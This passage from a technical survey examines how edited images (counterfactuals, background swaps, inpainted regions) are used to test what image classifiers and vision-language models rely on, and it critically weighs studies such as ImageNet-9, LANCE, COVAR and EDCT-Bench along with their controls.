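If the edit is realistic and the model's answer changes, the tester has found one change that is enough for this photograph and target class, but there may be others. Suppose a classifier switches from "husky" to "wolf" if the photograph has either snow or a longer muzzle. Lengthening the muzzle changes a few hundred pixels, whereas adding snow changes half the picture. The distance term therefore favours the muzzle edit, as does a mask limited to 5% of the image. The tester would see a sensible edit to the animal and might conclude that the classifier has no shortcut. Preferring small edits makes these methods less likely to reveal shortcuts that fill the background.

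Running the search several times with different noise doesn't necessarily help find different edits. Guo and colleagues ran it five times per image and measured how much the results differed, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average was 0.21 for DiME, 0.04 for MaskDiME and 0.02 for ACE. They attribute much of DiME's variety to irrelevant changes in the background. A more direct approach is to block the region that the first edit changed and search again. SCE does this, but Bender and Morik report that it rarely finds more than two different edits per image.

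The generator also affects how the edit looks, because only the second term in the guidance formula involves the classifier. Even if the classifier responds only to the corners of the mouth, the generator may add raised cheeks and visible teeth because these go with a smile in its training images. To separate the classifier's influence from the generator's, a tester can undo parts of the edit one at a time and run the classifier after each change. If the answer stays "smiling" with the original cheeks restored, the raised cheeks weren't necessary to change the classifier's answer.

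### Editing named concepts

Some methods search over concepts such as "blond hair" instead of pixels, which makes the edit easier to describe. Oueslati and colleagues build a layer of human-defined concepts into the diffusion model. The user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the relevant part of the image. Because concepts inside the generator guide the edit, a tester studying a separate classifier still has to run that classifier on the edited image.

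Bender and Morik's method, DiDAE, represents the image by a vector z from a model such as CLIP and divides the space of these vectors into directions, one per concept. It approximates the classifier under test by a linear score wᵀz, whose sign determines the answer. To flip the answer by changing concept k alone, it adds

δ = −2(wᵀz)/(wᵀv_k) · v_k,

where v_k is the concept's direction, and a diffusion model then turns the new vector into an image. The new score is wᵀz − 2wᵀz = −wᵀz, so the approximate classifier always changes its answer, whichever concept the tester picks. The length of the step is more informative. Suppose wᵀz is 1 and v_k has length 1. If wᵀv_k is 0.5 for the background, a step of length 4 is enough. If it is 0.05 for hair colour, the step has to be 40, which probably no longer corresponds to a realistic image. A short step suggests reliance on the concept, provided that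 the direction really isolates it and that the actual classifier also changes its answer.

Bender and Morik then used the edited images to repair classifiers. When an edit changed the classifier's answer but not the true feature, they added the edited image to the training data with its original label. For the classifier that judged the square's brightness, this raised the average accuracy over all combinations of label and background from 51.1% to 91.9%. The edits had evidently exposed the background shortcut, but this was a favourable case because the model that supplied z had been trained to output the background's brightness. For blond hair in celebrity portraits, where being male was the shortcut, accuracy rose only from 74.3% to 78.3%.

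### Whether the images help people

Vandenhende and colleagues tested whether their explanations could teach people to tell bird species apart. They hired 25 people online and used 155 pairs of species, labelled "class A" and "class B" to hide the species names. For each pair, participants first saw ten test photographs, and all of them chose the option "don't know". They then studied ten explanations in which everything but the swapped regions was blurred, and classified the same ten photographs again.

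When explanations were chosen at random, participants were right 80.5% of the time with the researchers' method, 76.7% with Goyal and colleagues' method and 77.4% with SCOUT, which uses heatmaps. When the researchers chose images on which their own method matched body parts better than the others did, the figures were 82.1%, 64.3% and 62.8%. That selection favours their method, so the first comparison is fairer. The study measures how well people learn about birds. An explanation that revealed a shortcut, such as a branch typical of one species, might have taught participants less about birds but more about the classifier.

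Sixt and colleagues addressed shortcuts more directly in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They generated pictures of artificial animals with biased attributes, so they knew which attributes mattered to their classifier, and asked 240 participants to identify those attributes. Counterfactual images helped about as much as a range of pictures shown with the classifier's predictions, although participants identified some attributes more accurately with the counterfactuals. Concept-based explanations helped less than the pictures with predictions.

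## Test sets made by editing backgrounds and objects

Instead of searching for an edit that flips a classifier's answer, a researcher can choose the edit in advance, such as moving every animal onto a railway track, apply it to many photographs, and measure how often the classifier is still right. The edits don't depend on the classifier, so one set of images can test many models. Building such a test set usually takes four steps:

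1. Take labelled photographs and outline the object in each one, by hand or with a segmenter.
2. Keep the object and replace the background, or remove some other object and fill the hole.
3. Discard the edited images whose label no longer holds.
4. Run the classifier on the originals and the edited images, and subtract the second accuracy from the first.

As with the measure of missingness bias, changes in the model's answers can cancel out. Accuracy does not fall if new backgrounds correct as many answers as they make wrong.

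### Removing objects from the surroundings

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz measured how much models rely on one object to recognise another in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018). They removed objects from photographs, filled the holes by inpainting, and recorded how the model's output changed for the things that remained. If a model labels a pavement less accurately once the parked car is gone, it was using the car as a cue. They tested classifiers by removing objects in any of COCO's 80 categories. They tested segmentation models on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs, by removing objects in 90 categories and measuring the effect on all 140.

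Jain and colleagues' test with blacked-out people had a similar aim, but an inpainted hole is less conspicuous than a black one. The inpainting network changes only the pixels in the area of the removed object. However, this approach works only for things that can be cut out of a picture, and Shetty and colleagues did not remove "stuff" such as sky or grass.

### Swapping backgrounds: ImageNet-9

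In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) replaced whole backgrounds. Their test set, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 450 test images per class. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from a photograph of the same class, so a fish gets the background from another fish photograph. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects what the background reveals about the class. Xiao and colleagues call this difference the BG-gap. They measured it for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on the nine broad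 classes.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original images | Same-class background | Random background | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| The nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the original images and the random backgrounds, and only the same-class version shows that they rely on backgrounds to different degrees. The first network loses 13.9 of its 19.9 points even when the background fits the object, probably because of rough edges, mismatched lighting and missing pieces of the object. Its BG-gap is less than half that of the second network. Across all the designs that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points for ImageNet-trained networks and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. The researchers could not explain why the second group relied more on backgrounds.

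Xiao and colleagues also report that about 35% of the images need their background to be classified correctly. They counted images that a network classified correctly in the original but not in Mixed-Rand. This count leaves out the same-class control, so the 35% includes images that the network got wrong because of the pasting.

They also found that networks trained only on pictures with the object covered up still named the right class 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds carry information about the class, but a network trained on normal pictures might ignore it. Testing such networks on backgrounds alone gives better evidence of whether they use it. The ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes was right 43.6% of the time and the one trained on all of ImageNet 17.8%, which matches the order of their BG-gaps.

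For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead. This is a worst case, since they could try many backgrounds for each object. The most effective insect background caused this error on 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

Training on images with random backgrounds largely removed the reliance on the background. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored 17.3 points higher on the Mixed-Rand test images than one trained on the original images, and its accuracy was only about 15% when it was shown backgrounds alone. It was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful cue.

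### Smaller changes with a diffusion model: ImageNet-E

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, tried to make edited images that stay close to ordinary ImageNet photographs, because pasted objects look artificial. They edited 4,352 photographs, mostly of animals, from 373 classes in 11 ways each, which gave 47,872 images. Some edits change the background, and others change the object's size, position or direction.

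They edit the background with a guided diffusion model, but steer it towards a busier or smoother texture instead of a target class. At each step, they put the original object back with a matching amount of noise. They measure how busy an image x is by

L_c = Σ |A(F(x))|.

F is the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns from coarse to fine, and A is the strength of each pattern. Stronger patterns mean a busier image. A positive weight λ steers the image toward a busier background, and a negative one steers it toward a smoother background.

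Busier backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.23 points on average, ranging from 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, to 15.3 points for CLIP. Li and colleagues also ran the procedure with λ = 0, so that it added and removed noise without steering the background. This control lowered accuracy by only about 1.6 points on average over the 16 models in their main comparison, but it lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.9 points, almost a third of CLIP's fall with busier backgrounds.

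Smoother backgrounds also lowered accuracy, by 7.3 points for ResNet-50, so extra clutter can't be the whole explanation. The edits control only how busy a background is, and not its content. The results therefore show that a classifier is sensitive to the background, but they can't show whether it associates ducks with water.

Object size mattered more than background texture. Shrinking the object to 5% of the image lowered accuracy by 18.34 points on average. Anyone comparing photographs with different backgrounds therefore has to consider whether the animals are also further away in some of them.

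### Changing one phrase of a caption: LANCE

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, specify their edits in words, which allows many more kinds of change:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example as "huskies pulling a dog sled".
2. A language model changes one phrase. It can replace the subject or another object, add or change an adjective, change the background, or turn the photograph into a painting or sculpture. A filter rejects changes to words that match the image's label.
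3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, redraws the photograph to fit the new caption while reusing much of the original layout.
4. A check with CLIP rejects the result if the change in the picture doesn't match the change in the caption.

Prabhu and colleagues applied this to 15 ImageNet classes for which models often rely on context, with 50 photographs per class. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.0%, and CLIP's fell from 56.3% to 48.3%. Background edits caused the largest absolute change in the probability of the correct class, a measure that counts rises as well as falls.

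As a control, they had the generator redraw each photograph from its unchanged caption. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed the same and CLIP's fell by 0.4 points, so redrawing alone had little effect on accuracy. But the generator was tuned to reproduce the original photograph, which is easier than changing part of it. Compared with the originals, the redrawn images had an FID of 13.6 and the edited ones 55.4. An edit can therefore damage an image in ways the control would not reveal.

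Some edits also made the label wrong. Fifteen people judged the original label still plausible for 95% of a sample of 50 edited images. If the label is wrong for the other 5%, even a perfect classifier would lose 5 points. ResNet-50 was right on about 80% of the originals, so wrong labels would account for about 4 of the 5.8 points it lost. This estimate is rough because the sample is small.

Individual edits can still suggest cues that nobody had thought of. Changing "car" to "bus" in the caption changed the probability of "seat belt" by 0.31 on average. When schnauzers replaced the huskies in front of a dog sled, ResNet-50's top answer changed from "dog sled" to "standard schnauzer". The network may well rely on the breed to recognise the sled. But "standard schnauzer" is also an ImageNet class, and it correctly describes the new picture even though it counts as an error.

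### Checking whether the object survived the edit

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LANCE's background edits also damage the object. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the edits lowered the average accuracy of seven classifiers from 97.7% to 85.4%, a fall of 12.3 points. With the backgrounds hidden, accuracy was 84.4% on the original objects and 71.6% on the objects from LANCE's images, a difference of 12.8 points. The loss was just as large without the new backgrounds, so changes to the objects could account for all of it. Hiding the background may itself distort the classifiers' answers, but it would do so in both sets of images.

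Malik and colleagues outline the object with a fast version of SAM, then use an inpainting model to draw everything else from a text prompt. The seven classifiers lost different amounts of accuracy depending on the prompt.

| Prompt for the new background | Average accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 97.7% | – |
| "A picture of a" and the class name | 94.7% | 3.0 |
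| Automatic caption of the original photograph | 91.1% | 6.6 |
| Vivid colours | 83.4% | 14.3 |
| Textures | 81.6% | 16.2 |

The caption describes the original scene, so the third row is close to a control in which the generator redraws the original background. The fall in this row is nearly half as large as the fall with vivid colours.

The starting accuracy is also too high for a fair comparison, because Malik and colleagues selected photographs that the same seven classifiers mostly got right. The classifiers will have got some of these right only narrowly, and even a harmless change would turn some of those into errors. Malik and colleagues did not use CLIP to select the photographs, and its accuracy rose from 77.4% to 80.6% when the prompt contained the class name. They suggest that this is because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret the prompt. The new backgrounds may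 therefore contain things that CLIP associates with the class.

### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a much larger test set, COVAR, to measure CLIP's reliance on backgrounds separately from other difficulties. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, ranging from chimpanzee and slug to dishwasher and suspension bridge. They then used Emu2, an image-editing model, to place every object in the same 20 settings, such as a beach, a snowy landscape, a living room and a railway track, instructing it to edit only the background. This produced 33,000 images.

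Each of these images also has 11 variations: four smaller scales, two new viewpoints, a horizontal and a vertical flip, a shift, a crop and a rotation. Including the 33,000 images themselves, that makes 396,000 images. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the scale by placing the image on a larger canvas and using a generator to fill in the additional surroundings.

The main version of CLIP studied, ViT-B/16, had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Its accuracy was on average 23.78 percentage points lower on the 33,000 images than on the original photographs, but the drop varied greatly between classes. Accuracy barely changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that live by streams).

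Other versions of CLIP mostly had trouble with the same classes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the effects come from the classes and the data, not from one model's peculiarities. But if Emu2 tends to distort slugs more than warplanes, every model would do worse on slugs. There were also exceptions, such as barn spiders, where the fall was about 80% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but about 20% for ViT-B/16 on the same images.

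The further variations often lowered accuracy more than the new backgrounds did. ViT-B/16 correctly classified 52.2% of the images with new backgrounds. Flipping them horizontally made almost no difference, but accuracy fell to 35.2% when they were upside down, 26.1% from new viewpoints and 25.0% at smaller scales.

### Sorting the errors in CounterAnimals

Wang and colleagues' CounterAnimals (2024) uses unedited photographs. According to *SwordBench* (2026), they show 45 kinds of animal and come from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife. One part of the set shows the animals in their typical habitat and the other shows them on unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP does worse on the second part, which suggests that it relies on the background.

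The photographs are unedited, as *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) points out, so no generator can have damaged the animals. But the test compares photographs that happen to differ, rather than changing a photograph and comparing the two versions. Agarwal and colleagues note, for example, that flamingos have different poses in the two parts. They also describe the parts as an easy and a hard set, divided by CLIP's accuracy. If so, some of CLIP's drop in accuracy would come from how the photographs were chosen.

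To find out how many errors were due to the background, Agarwal and colleagues sorted them as follows:

1. They computed a heatmap with CCI, which blocks clusters of patches one at a time, for the wrong label that CLIP had given.
2. They outlined the foreground with Grounded SAM, which finds objects from a text prompt.
3. If the heatmap overlapped more with the background than with the foreground, they counted the error as background-driven.
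4. For the remaining errors, they gave GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, the names of the correct and the predicted class. If it judged the two visually similar, like a siamang and a chimpanzee, they counted the error as a fine-grained confusion.

CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. The background-driven share was 6.23% for the easy set and 7.26% for the hard set, while fine-grained confusions made up 60.4% across both. These must be shares of the errors, not of all images, because 60.4% is higher than either error rate. Background-driven errors therefore rose from 2.0% to 3.4% of all images, which explains only 1.4 of the 14.5 additional points of error. By this count, CounterAnimals provides little evidence about CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

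The same analysis of COVAR gives a higher share. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to 18 models, including versions of SigLIP, a successor to CLIP with a different training objective. The table shows six of the 18 models, with the type of image encoder followed by its patch size in pixels.

| Model (training data) | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Accuracy, smaller scale | Background-driven share of errors |
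|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (DataComp) | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (DataComp) | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (LAION) | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 (WebLI) | 54.8% | 36.0% | 25.6% | 45.7% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 378 pixels (DFN) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate but still rely on the background. Since larger models make fewer errors, the background causes fewer errors in total even if its share of errors stays constant. With new backgrounds, it causes errors on 7.5% of all images for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 5.5% for the ViT-H/14. The researchers also credit carefully filtered training data, such as DataComp, with reducing this reliance, but the evidence is mixed. With ViT-B/32, the background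 causes 23.6% of errors for the model trained on DataComp and 14.0% for the one trained on OpenAI's data.

### Whether lower accuracy shows reliance on the background

Agarwal and colleagues' figures leave most of the fall in accuracy on COVAR unexplained. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by 23.8 points, but only 7.5% of the images had a background-driven error. That leaves at least 16 points unexplained, even though Emu2 was prompted to change only the background. Either the edits did other damage or CCI undercounts background-driven errors.

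CCI could miss the background's influence because a heatmap shows what contributes most to one label's score, not what decides between two labels. Suppose the jaguar in a photograph contributes 0.200 to CLIP's similarity with "jaguar" and 0.195 to its similarity with "cheetah". A forest background adds 0.02 to "jaguar", and a savanna adds 0.02 to "cheetah". CLIP would then choose "jaguar" in the forest (0.220 to 0.195) and "cheetah" in the savanna (0.215 to 0.200), although only the background changed. But the heatmap for "cheetah" would give the animal 91% of the weight (0.195 of 0.215), so Agarwal and colleagues' procedure would record a fine-grained confusion.

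This problem could affect many of the errors, because similar species often live in different habitats. The background may have caused some of the 60.4% of errors in CounterAnimals that count as fine-grained confusions.

Agarwal and colleagues' method of outlining the foreground also reduces the share of errors attributed to the background. They prompt Grounded SAM with the words "foreground objects" as well as the class name, so that distracting objects such as a bucket become part of the foreground. If CLIP relies on the bucket instead of the animal, the error doesn't count as background-driven.

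For small objects, the bias may run the other way. Agarwal and colleagues enlarged the canvas by up to eight times. If that means eight times the width, an object that originally filled the picture would be 28 pixels wide, less than two patches of a ViT-B/16 and less than one of a ViT-B/32. CCI can't separate an object from its surroundings within a single patch. The high background shares at smaller scales, especially for ViT-B/32, may therefore be partly an artifact of the measurement.

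The other explanation is that the edits themselves lower accuracy. Emu2 may redraw the object badly, as LANCE seems to. COVAR also puts every object in every setting, so many of its scenes are very strange, such as a suspension bridge in a living room. These images are out-of-distribution, and a model's errors on them may be weak evidence of what it relies on in ordinary photographs. In other cases the background fits an ImageNet class, such as "seashore", which is a fair label for many of the beach scenes.

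Control edits can separate some of these effects. COVAR's figure of 23.78 points comes from comparing edited images with untouched photographs, so it includes any effects of Emu2's editing that don't depend on the new setting. Four of the earlier studies included an edit that can serve as a control. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet.

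| Study | Control edit | Fall with control | Main edit | Fall with main edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Background of the same class | 13.9 | Background of a random class | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Noise added and removed | 2.0 | Busier background | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| Prabhu and colleagues | Redrawn from the same caption | 0.0 | One phrase changed | 5.8 | 5.8 |
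| Malik and colleagues | Background redrawn from the photograph's caption | 4.6 | Vividly coloured background | 10.3 | 5.7 |

The differences can't be compared between studies because the photographs and edits vary. The controls also rule out different things. Adding and removing noise, or redrawing a picture from the same caption, leaves the scene almost unchanged, so these controls detect damage from the generator but not the effect of having any new background at all. Xiao and colleagues' control does include a new background, with the same cut edges as the main edit, so the remaining 6.0 points are good evidence that the network relies on information about the class in the background.

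COVAR's images would allow a similar comparison, because Emu2 placed the great white sharks both in a calm ocean and on an empty highway. If the sharks were equally intact in both settings and CLIP recognised them much more often in the ocean, the redrawing alone would probably not explain the difference.

Agarwal and colleagues also counted which labels CLIP gave most often in each setting. On railway tracks, it often answered "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object had nothing to do with trains. In one example, it recognised an African elephant on railway tracks but called it a freight car once the elephant was smaller. Bad drawing could make an elephant hard to recognise, but it would not explain why CLIP mistook it for a train in particular. These errors are therefore stronger evidence that CLIP relies on the background than the average fall in accuracy is, unless Emu2 added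 trains to the tracks.

Another way to test the background's influence is to remove it. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmenter to divide images into objects, then classified a single object without its surroundings. This improved accuracy on all five of their test sets with misleading backgrounds or neighbouring objects, including CounterAnimals. However, one version of the method places the object on grey and enlarges it to fill the image, which also makes small animals easier to recognise. One of their two methods for selecting the object picks the segment that gives the correct label the highest probability. This requires knowing the label in advance, and Rubinstein and colleagues propose it only for measuring what good segments could achieve.

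*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* uses the CounterAnimals photographs in a test that is less affected by differences in pose and distance. It pairs two similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and trains a classifier on photographs in which one appears only on snow and the other only on grass. The test photographs include the reverse pairings. If the classifier merely has trouble with unfamiliar poses, its accuracy on these should fall towards 50%, the level of guessing, whereas if it relies on the background, it will be wrong nearly every time. Accuracy far below 50% is therefore hard to explain without the background. Because the classifier is trained on a deliberately biased set, the test measures how easily it can learn the shortcut from a model's features, not whether CLIP uses the shortcut when it matches photographs with phrases.

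## Testing vision-language models with edited images

A VLM can sometimes answer a question about a picture without using the picture. It predicts each token (a word or part of a word) of its answer from the image, the question and the text it has written so far, and often the question is enough. *Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a science quiz item that asks for the mass of a cement truck but has only a blank square for an image. The VLM picked the expected answer from "20 tons", "20 pounds" and "20 ounces", and the benchmark counted it as correct.

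The same habit causes errors when a picture contradicts what is usual. Three VLMs answered "two" when asked how many arms a pair of glasses had and how many handles a rolling pin had, although the pictures showed only one of each. The pictures come from the FREAK benchmark, on which one of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right only 12.2% of the time. Such errors don't prove that a model ignored the picture, because it may have used the right region and misread it.

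Answers in sentences are also harder to score than a classifier's labels. "Tennis" and "They are playing tennis" mean the same thing, and a VLM may word its answer differently each time even if nobody edits the image. A tester can restrict the VLM to a few fixed answers, have another model judge whether the meaning changed, or measure how much less probable the original answer becomes after the edit. Feng (2026), in *VC-OPD*, does the last of these token by token. If v is the original image, ṽ the altered one, x the question and y_t the t-th token of the answer, the token's dependence on the image is

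Δ_t = log p(y_t | x, v, y_<t) − log p(y_t | x, ṽ, y_<t),

where y_<t is the text before that token. Only a small share of tokens had large values, mostly early in the answer. An average over the whole sentence can therefore hide a strong effect. If two tokens out of 20 each have a value of 1.5 and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.15.

A value near zero can also be misleading. Suppose an answer begins "The light is red, so you should". The next word will be "stop" with or without the picture, so its Δ_t is close to zero. But the advice still relies on the traffic light, because the image determined the earlier word "red".

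### Editing the evidence that a model cites

VLMs can explain their answers, and a tester can check whether an explanation holds up. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, do this by editing whatever the explanation cites:

1. They ask the VLM a question about an image, and then ask it to explain its answer.
2. A language model lists the visual features that the explanation cites, such as the oval shape of a ball, and keeps the two most important.
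3. The language model writes an editing instruction for each feature. An image editor, either FLUX.2 or Gemini Image, carries them out one after the other, so the second edit builds on the first.
4. A program checks that each edit changed the right part of the image.
5. They ask the VLM the same question about the edited image and request a new explanation.
6. A language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited image.

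In one example, a VLM based its answer on the strings of a racket. After the editor replaced them with a solid surface like that of a paddle, the VLM gave the same answer and cited the strings again.

For the check in step 4, an object detector finds the target and SAM 2 outlines it. They use the original image if the edit changes or removes something, and the edited image if it adds something. The program widens the outline slightly, aligns the two images, and marks every pixel where the colour or local structure clearly differs. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30% of those outside it did. If it fails, the editor tries once more, which fixes about a fifth of the failures. Ding and colleagues leave out the rest.

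These limits are loose for small objects. If a racket covers 50,000 pixels of a million-pixel image, an edit can pass with 6,000 changed pixels on the racket and 280,000 elsewhere. The check also measures only how much changed, so an edit can pass even if the instruction asks for a round football and the editor draws a different rugby ball.

Such a mistake would affect the score because the judge in step 6 is given the editing instructions but not the images. It grades answers as if the editor had followed the instructions, so a VLM that correctly reported an oval ball would fail. This is probably uncommon, since two people reviewed 128 edits and the automatic check agreed with one of them on 90% and with the other on 95%.

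The judge scores the answer and the explanation separately, each as 0 or 1. The binary score for an edit is the product of the two, so it is 1 only if both fit the edited image. A VLM's overall score is the average over all edits. The benchmark has 300 pairs of images and questions: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about the positions and directions of objects.

| Model | Answer fits after one edit | Explanation fits after one edit | Overall binary score |
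|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from the table about the strongest current VLMs. In every row, the answer fits the edited image more often than the explanation does, so a VLM sometimes updates its answer but still cites something in its explanation that is no longer in the picture.

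The differences between neighbouring rows are too small to rank the models. Five runs of the whole test on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The score also depends on the language model that selects the features and judges the answers. When GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3 in both roles, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.54 with FLUX.2 as the editor and from 0.61 to 0.53 with Gemini Image. Switching only the editor changed the score by about 0.01. Because both roles changed at once, the drop may have come from stricter judging or from features that led to harder edits.

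The judge's scores are close to people's. Of 100 edits that two people could both score, they agreed on 88, and the judge gave the same score on 83 of those 88.

### What a pass or a failure means

A VLM can be right to give the same answer after an edit. If it answers "car" and cites the headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor then removes the headlights, "car" is still correct because the other parts are enough to identify it. Ding and colleagues therefore accept the old answer as long as the new explanation no longer mentions headlights. They judge the answer by whether the edited scene still supports it, not by whether the VLM needed the headlights to produce it.

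This is also why a pass is weak evidence about the first explanation. Suppose a VLM recognises cars by their outline alone and, when prompted for reasons, lists parts that cars usually have. It first lists the headlights. After they are edited out, it outputs "car" again and lists the tyres, which are still visible. It passes, although its classification never relied on headlights or tyres. Ding and colleagues treat a pass only as a failure to find an inconsistency, and do not claim that it confirms the explanation.

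A pass is more informative when the edit should change the answer. In one photograph, a VLM identified a cat as a domestic shorthair by its coat. When the editor gave the cat a Siamese coat, the VLM changed its answer to "Siamese". If nothing else in the picture changed, the VLM must rely on the coat.

A failure doesn't show whether the VLM answered from habit or tried to use the edited part and misread it. All six models did worst on the spatial questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.43 on these and 0.65 on the driving questions. Judging which way an object faces is hard for VLMs, so misreading probably explains some of these failures.

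An experiment on 48 driving scenes has the same ambiguity. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right number of axles on a vehicle 69.0% of the time in the original photographs but 34.5% in the edited ones. It may have been guessing the usual number for that kind of vehicle, but edited axles may also be harder to count. Having the editor redraw the vehicle with the same number of axles would help separate these explanations.

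### Searching for regions that change the answer

A test that edits only what an explanation cites would miss anything else the answer relies on. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, instead search the image for regions that affect the answer. Their method, CSGR, repeatedly asks a VLM the same question, which has a fixed set of answers, and measures how often the VLM answers correctly.

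CSGR first uses a trained segmentation model, Mask2Former, to divide the image into regions, seven on average. It replaces each region in turn by inpainting with Stable Diffusion 2, and selects the one whose replacement most lowers the VLM's share of correct answers. It then adds more regions in the same way until no addition lowers the share by more than a set threshold. For example, a VLM might answer correctly in nine out of ten attempts on the original image, in five with region A replaced, and in one with A and B replaced. If replacing a third region makes no further difference, CSGR selects only A and B.

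The search resembles SEDC, but it looks for a drop in accuracy instead of a changed label. It also has trouble with redundant cues, because it stops immediately if no single region has enough effect.

Jojic and colleagues run the search separately with two VLMs, Qwen3-VL 32B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, and keep only the regions that both searches select. They then replace these regions together and check that both VLMs become less accurate. This produced a result for 2,019 of 5,000 questions. In a trial with 100 questions, the two VLMs agreed on regions for 45. A majority vote gave results for 60 questions with three VLMs and for 71 with five. But a majority can select a region that one of the VLMs doesn't rely on, so the extra results are weaker evidence of what any particular model relies on.

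CSGR's results are harder to interpret because of how it fills the regions. Before inpainting, a VLM receives the question and the correct answer, and lists what should or shouldn't appear in the region to make that answer false. The inpainting model then uses this list as its prompt. Like RCSB, CSGR therefore tests whether new content in a region can change the answer, even if the original content had no influence on it.

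Jojic and colleagues report that on counting questions, CSGR sometimes selects the background instead of the objects, because the inpainting model can add more objects there. On questions about whether an object casts a shadow, it may select the object but not the shadow.

On 50 questions, CSGR's regions had an average IoU of 0.74 with regions people marked as relevant, compared with 0.63 for boxes from MOLMO2, a VLM trained to point at things. The comparison favours CSGR because it includes only questions for which CSGR had found a result. Jojic and colleagues don't treat the human regions as the truth about the model.

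They also used CSGR's regions as training data. Qwen3-VL 8B reached 82.3% accuracy on new questions from the same benchmark when trained on the answers alone, and 85.8% when also trained to direct its attention to these regions. On two of three other benchmarks, the gain was less than half a point. The regions are useful for training, but a region can help a model learn to answer correctly even if the VLMs used in the search didn't rely on it.

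### Comparing a region with others of the same size

CSGR doesn't measure how much the answer would change if the inpainting model altered an irrelevant region just as strongly. *Evidence-RL* adds this comparison. It starts with a box, taken from COCO's human annotations, around an object that is likely to matter for the question. It then selects other regions of the same size that don't overlap with the box, and applies the same intervention to each.

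The intervention replaces visual tokens, which are the vectors that the VLM's image encoder passes to its language model. Each token in the region gets the average value of the tokens nearby. If y is the VLM's original answer, I the image, q the question and I_Ω the version with region Ω replaced, the drop is

s(Ω) = log p(y | I, q) − log p(y | I_Ω, q).

The method then compares the drop for the evidence region with the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the drops for the other regions:

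m = tanh((s(evidence) − μ)/σ).

The function tanh limits the result, called the margin, to values between −1 and 1. The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid division by zero. Suppose three other regions have drops of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.24. If the evidence region has a drop of 0.6, the margin is only 0.39, even though 0.6 might look like clear evidence of reliance on its own. One of the other regions has an even larger drop. If the evidence region has a drop of 1.5, the margin is almost 1.

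Editing other regions is a better control than leaving the image untouched, because any missingness bias should affect those regions too, and subtracting their average effect removes much of it. In a test on a VLM before any further training, the measured effect was 1.534 for the evidence regions and 0.566 for random regions. More than a third of the apparent effect therefore occurred even when the region was chosen at random.

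Random regions often contain only sky or floor, so part of the remaining difference could arise because removing any object has a larger effect than removing background. Two further results are evidence against this explanation. Regions containing an object of the wrong category had an effect of only 0.319, and when a box around a random object replaced the evidence region, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. The original evidence regions had a larger effect than random regions in 63.6% of cases, compared with 48.7% for the random objects, which is about chance. In the more than a third of cases where the evidence region had no larger effect than a random one, the box may be wrong for the question, or the VLM may not have relied on it.

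A small drop is weak evidence because tokens outside the box may contain some information about the object. The same limitation applies when CCI blocks patches in CLIP.

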